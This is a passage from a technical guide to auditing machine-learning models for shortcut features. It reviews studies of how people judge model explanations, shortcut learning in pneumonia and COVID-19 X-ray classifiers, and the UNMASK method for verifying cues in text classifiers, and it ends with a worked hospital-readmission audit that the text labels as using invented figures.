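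People also trust a model more when its display looks thorough. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone. They showed eight of its predictions to 83 people in three groups. One group saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also saw accuracy figures, and the last saw those figures plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of each candidate's scores.

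All this information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The group with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Following the model accounted for 89% of that group's mistakes, compared with 75% in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule, but 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

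The researchers had deliberately left out feature importance, which would have shown that no other feature mattered. The experiment is therefore evidence against impressive but irrelevant displays, not against explanation methods in general. An audit report can easily become such a display if it includes every plot the software produces.

Readers may also be unable to tell when an explanation is wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to learn how a simulated AI sorted wavy lines into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each line marked the part that supposedly determined the decision. The highlight was fully correct for one group and overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new lines.

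Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than guessing. Some who predicted the decisions well described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. An auditor's sense of understanding a model is therefore least informative when the explanation is faulty.

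Uninformative explanations can make people worse at predicting a model's decisions than no explanation at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this result from an experiment with 242 people and a biased model for telling huskies from wolves.

### When explanations helped

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest recent positive result. Its 818 participants each saw seven loan scenarios with explanations. About three-quarters of them were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The main model strongly favoured men, approving 24% of them and 1.4% of women in a test. One scenario compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model approved just one of them.

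The researchers ran three experiments, each comparing two groups of about 75 people. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the size and direction of each feature's effect to ICE-style curves | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
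| Keeping the unfair model but using a more complicated display | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People noticed real unfairness, and they noticed more of it when the plots showed each feature's effect explicitly. But the effects were small. If the scores were normally distributed, an effect size (d) of 0.33 would mean that a random person who saw the unfair model had about a 59% chance of perceiving more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one. A more complicated display reduced perceived bias almost as much as making the model fairer did.

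This fault was also easier to recognise than most. Sex was one of only five features, and bias against women is a familiar problem. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex or age was among the features. A proxy such as a postcode would probably have made people less suspicious.

Knowing what to look for seems to help more than general caution. The warning about bedrooms and bathrooms worked because it named the problem. In the study of dog-breed models by Adebayo and colleagues, the only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had both a warning about spurious cues and scores for named concepts. Estimating prices before seeing the model may have helped for a similar reason, since people had to look at each apartment first. Before opening a plot, an auditor can similarly sketch the curve that a sound model should produce.

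The evidence on subject knowledge is mixed. The clinicians' knowledge didn't protect them from the biased model, but Baer and colleagues describe an earlier study of bird identification in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts most. Knowledge may help mainly when something prompts people to use it, as when the data scientists had to say whether a model from 1994 would still work.

There is less evidence on whether people find faults more easily when they can compare a suspect model with a clean one. In the loan study, each person saw only one of the two models. Everyone saw the matched man and woman, so the study can't show how much comparing them helped. OSCAR uses a reference model, but the comparison is calculated rather than made by a person.

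Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that the model put a high price on every bathroom, and they used this fault to choose apartments that it would overprice. The participants had the same coefficients, but nobody had asked them to look for apartments on which the model would fail.

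## Confirming a suspicion by direct tests, with a worked audit

In the apartment study, the researchers used the coefficients to predict where the model would fail. An auditor can likewise use any explanation as a source of hypotheses to test on the model itself.

### Four direct tests

The simplest test is to change only the suspected feature and count how many predictions change. This means overwriting one column in a table, or adding or erasing a marker in an image, as in the spurious score from the planted-cue tests. If predictions change, the model responded to the edit, but not necessarily to the feature, because the edit may also have left a visible seam or created a patient who couldn't exist. The auditor therefore needs a control, such as an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. If no prediction changes in n examples, the true share of predictions that would change could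 still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so 300 unchanged predictions rule out only shares above about 1%.

Auditors can avoid editing examples if they have real ones in which the cue and the answer disagree. For the model that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drain, these would include X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs. Much lower accuracy on these X-rays suggests that the model relies on the drain, although an untreated collapse may also be smaller and harder to see. Such examples are also often scarce. If the cue agrees with the answer 95% of the time, 1,000 held-out examples contain only 50 where it doesn't, and a measured accuracy of 60% on those 50 has a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. Delzer and Bender found that having too few of these examples in the validation data also makes it hard to choose among repaired models.

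Testing the model on data from another site or a later period shows whether its accuracy depends on local conditions. A drop doesn't show which condition is responsible, since the new site may have different patients or define the disease differently. Accuracy can also hold steady when the model relies on a shortcut that works at both sites. The size of any drop depends partly on the measure. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several networks across four public collections of X-rays and found that AUROC fell less, and less often, than AUPRC, which focuses on how well a model finds positive cases. But AUPRC also depends on how common the disease is, so part of a drop in AUPRC can occur without any change in the model's ability.

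Retraining without the feature shows how much accuracy the developers would lose by removing it. But like any refitting score, the result describes the new model rather than the current one. Accuracy may also hold up only because the new model relies on a proxy for the feature, in which case the fault remains.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

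Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%). A model that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network's AUROC of 0.931 therefore came partly from telling the hospitals apart.

To test this directly, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each source. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the rate within each source changed.

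| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC on held-out data from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted whether a patient had pneumonia, the better the network did on new data from the hospitals it was trained on, and generally the worse it did on data from elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than the original drop in performance, which could have had other causes. For example, Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

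Heatmaps gave only supporting evidence, because Zech and colleagues drew them for a separate network trained to recognise the hospital. They showed how a network could do this, but not what the pneumonia network used. The separate network recognised the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Erasing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

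A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error on the test images. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

The external result is imprecise because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The combined network still scored higher there than networks trained on data from the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although the intervals overlap. Pooling the data therefore didn't clearly harm performance in Indiana, but it made the internal test result a poor guide to performance there.

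### COVID-19 models and the swapped markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on infected patients' X-rays from one source and uninfected patients' X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. The original papers described how to build the models but didn't supply the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The results therefore concern a common way of building models, not any particular hospital's software.

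One data set copied the usual recipe, with infected patients mostly from figures in scientific articles and uninfected ones from the NIH. The other seemed safer, because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | Held-out data from the same source | The other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

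Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks trained on mixed sources lost about half their advantage over guessing. To check two other explanations, the researchers also tested simpler models and a network trained to recognise only infections that a radiologist could see in the image. These lost accuracy too.

They used explanations to look for the shortcuts only after this. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like infected ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed markers as well. The COVID-19 networks usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, but this couldn't show whether the markers mattered because so much else had changed too.

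The researchers therefore swapped only the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. For the uninfected patient, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to just under 50%. For the infected patient, it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. Neither prediction crossed a 50% threshold, so a count of changed diagnoses would have been zero. The change is clearer in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient and fell by 5.63 for the infected one.

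As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of these have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1). It was 0.005 for the uninfected patient, so four random patches had a larger effect, and 0.001 for the infected patient, so none did. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they usually appeared in infected patients' X-rays, also raised the predicted odds more than swapping random patches did.

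Even the external test probably made the networks look better than they were. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, almost equally well in both data sets. If either is related to infection in both places, a network can use it as a shortcut without losing accuracy on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the half that disappeared in the external test, but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts like these.

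Joseph Janizek, one of the study's two lead researchers, said in an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays. The problems became clear only across many images. His colleague Alex DeGrave thought the models were rarely or never used clinically.

An auditor can also check whether a shortcut is available before training anything on the task. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the property could serve as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated the two groups in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Such a result shows only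 that a model could use the property, so the auditor still needs to test the model itself.

### Proposing and verifying cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both steps for text classifiers. Their main example is a task with pairs of sentences, in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method works as follows:

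1. A language model reads training examples without their answers and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. The program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that predict an answer in two separate parts of it.
3. It finds examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer, and checks whether the classifier gives that answer more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
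4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. If the probability of the associated answer falls by enough, and the fall is statistically significant, the cue counts as verified.

For the sentence pairs, 625 suggestions led to ten final patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these patterns on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. All ten passed step 3 for both models, but tests on the rewritten examples verified only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the answer when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

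| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Fall in probability after removal | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT |
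| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The last pattern had the strongest association with an answer in the data, yet failed verification for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this example is doubtful because there may have been too few examples for a significant result. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and its fall of 7.4 points is close to that of the verified negation cue.

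The film-review results are more convincing. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predicted the verdict well, but removing them moved BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed verification. Since each rewritten review had to keep its meaning, the result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words. It could still depend, and should, on other words that express the same opinion.

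The method's main weakness is that rewriting a text can change its correct answer. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct answer. If the other six had each lowered the probability by 100 percentage points, the average would have fallen by 6 points even if the model did not rely on the cue. That worst case is unlikely, but a 6-point fall is nearly as large as the weakest verified effects. When several patterns occur in the same text, the method also removes them together, so the fall may overstate what each contributes.

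Verification doesn't show that a cue is spurious, either. In a model that detects toxic comments, all ten patterns passed verification, including mentions of religion and words such as "idiot". A model that treats any mention of religion as toxic has a fault, but an insult is fair evidence of toxicity.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified cues to retrain the models and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which having many words in common often points to the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy rose from about 52%, barely better than guessing, to 65%, and its accuracy on the original task fell by at most 1.2 points. The method can find only cues that a short piece of code can express, so it misses cues such as a writing style.

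### A complete audit with invented figures

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. In a test on 1,000 held-out patients, 380 of whom returned, the model is right for 900. A second hospital wants to use it, and an auditor has to decide whether it will work there. These figures are invented, but Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) report a related real case in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

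In the permutation importance test, shuffling the scanner column, which records whether a patient had a portable or a fixed chest scan, lowers accuracy by 16 points. Shuffling the number of earlier admissions lowers it by 11 points, and shuffling the number of days since the last stay lowers it by 6. The type of scanner can't cause a patient to return to hospital, so the auditor suspects that the model is using it as a shortcut.

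Each patient's ICE curve has only two points, one for each scanner. For 600 patients the line is almost flat. For the other 400, the predicted risk rises from about 0.2 with the fixed scanner to 0.8 with the portable one. The average rise across all patients is 0.24, which describes neither group. Most of the 400 have inconclusive test results, and for them the scanner determines the prediction.

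In the correlation check, 61% of the 500 patients who had a portable scan returned, compared with 15% of the other 500. Staff say they use the portable scanner for people too ill to leave their beds. Every ward except the emergency department has only one kind of scanner, so the ward can act as a proxy for scanner type.

The auditor also compares accuracy on patients who fit the scanner pattern (97%) with accuracy on the 268 who don't (71%). This gap exaggerates the problem, because patients who break the pattern are harder to predict anyway. Among the 600 patients with flat lines, whose predictions the scanner hardly affects, accuracy is still 94% for those who fit the pattern and 83% for those who don't.

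A model retrained without the scanner column is right 87.5% of the time, but accuracy falls to 80% when the ward column is removed as well. The first retrained model was using the ward in place of the scanner, so its accuracy does not show that the scanner hardly mattered to the original model.

**Edited inputs.** Switching the scanner changes the yes-or-no prediction for the 400 patients with steep lines. But many of the edited records are impossible, because they pair a ward with a scanner it doesn't have. The auditor repeats the test on the 250 patients from the emergency department, which uses both scanners. The prediction changes for 100 of them, again 40%, so impossible combinations don't explain the result.

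**External test.** At the second hospital, staff use whichever scanner is free. The auditor tests all three models on 1,000 of its patients.

| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 74% |
| Retrained without the scanner | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Retrained without the scanner and ward | 80% | 80% |

Different patients or record-keeping could also have caused the original model's drop in accuracy. To check, the auditor switches the recorded scanner for the second hospital's patients too. The model is still right for 90% of the 600 patients whose predictions don't change, but for only 50% of the 400 whose predictions do, so the whole drop is among patients whose predictions depend on the scanner.

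The column for days since the last stay also looked suspicious, but the auditor finds no sign of a leak. If the database updated this column when a patient returned, a low number would reveal the return. The auditor sets it to 10 days for the 550 patients who had been in hospital before, and only four predictions change. Retraining without the column leaves accuracy at 90%, and the database's log shows that staff filled it in before discharge. The column's high importance score came mostly from impossible records created by shuffling, such as patients with three earlier admissions but no last one. When the auditor shuffles the column only among patients with an earlier stay, accuracy falls by 0.2 points.

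The original model shouldn't be used at the second hospital. The version without the scanner and ward is more accurate there, though less accurate at the first hospital. The first hospital could keep the original as long as it assigns scanners in the same way, but buying a few more portable scanners might make the model unreliable.

### What an audit report should record

An audit report should let another person repeat the audit and see what its conclusion covers. It should identify the exact version of the model, since a retrained one may rely on different features. It should also include the suspicions the auditor dismissed, or the next auditor may spend days on the same false alarm. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

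| Item | What to record | Readmission audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The suspected fault and the planned use | Does the model depend on the scanner, and will it work at the second hospital? |
| Method | Each method and what its result measures | Permutation importance (loss of accuracy) and ICE curves (change in predicted risk) |
| Settings | Number of shuffles, replacement values or baseline, random seeds and software versions | 30 shuffles of the whole column; both scanner values for every patient |
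| Data | Source, dates, size and any exclusions | 1,000 held-out patients from the first hospital and 1,000 from the second, all adults |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, and whether they describe this model or the training procedure | Accuracy of 90% (88–92%) and 74% (71–77%), for this model only |
| Confirming test | The result, the control and other explanations checked | Switching the scanner changed 40% of predictions, including in the department that uses both |
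| Not examined | Groups, features and conditions that nobody tested | Children, differences between ethnic groups, and shortcuts in the other laboratory columns |
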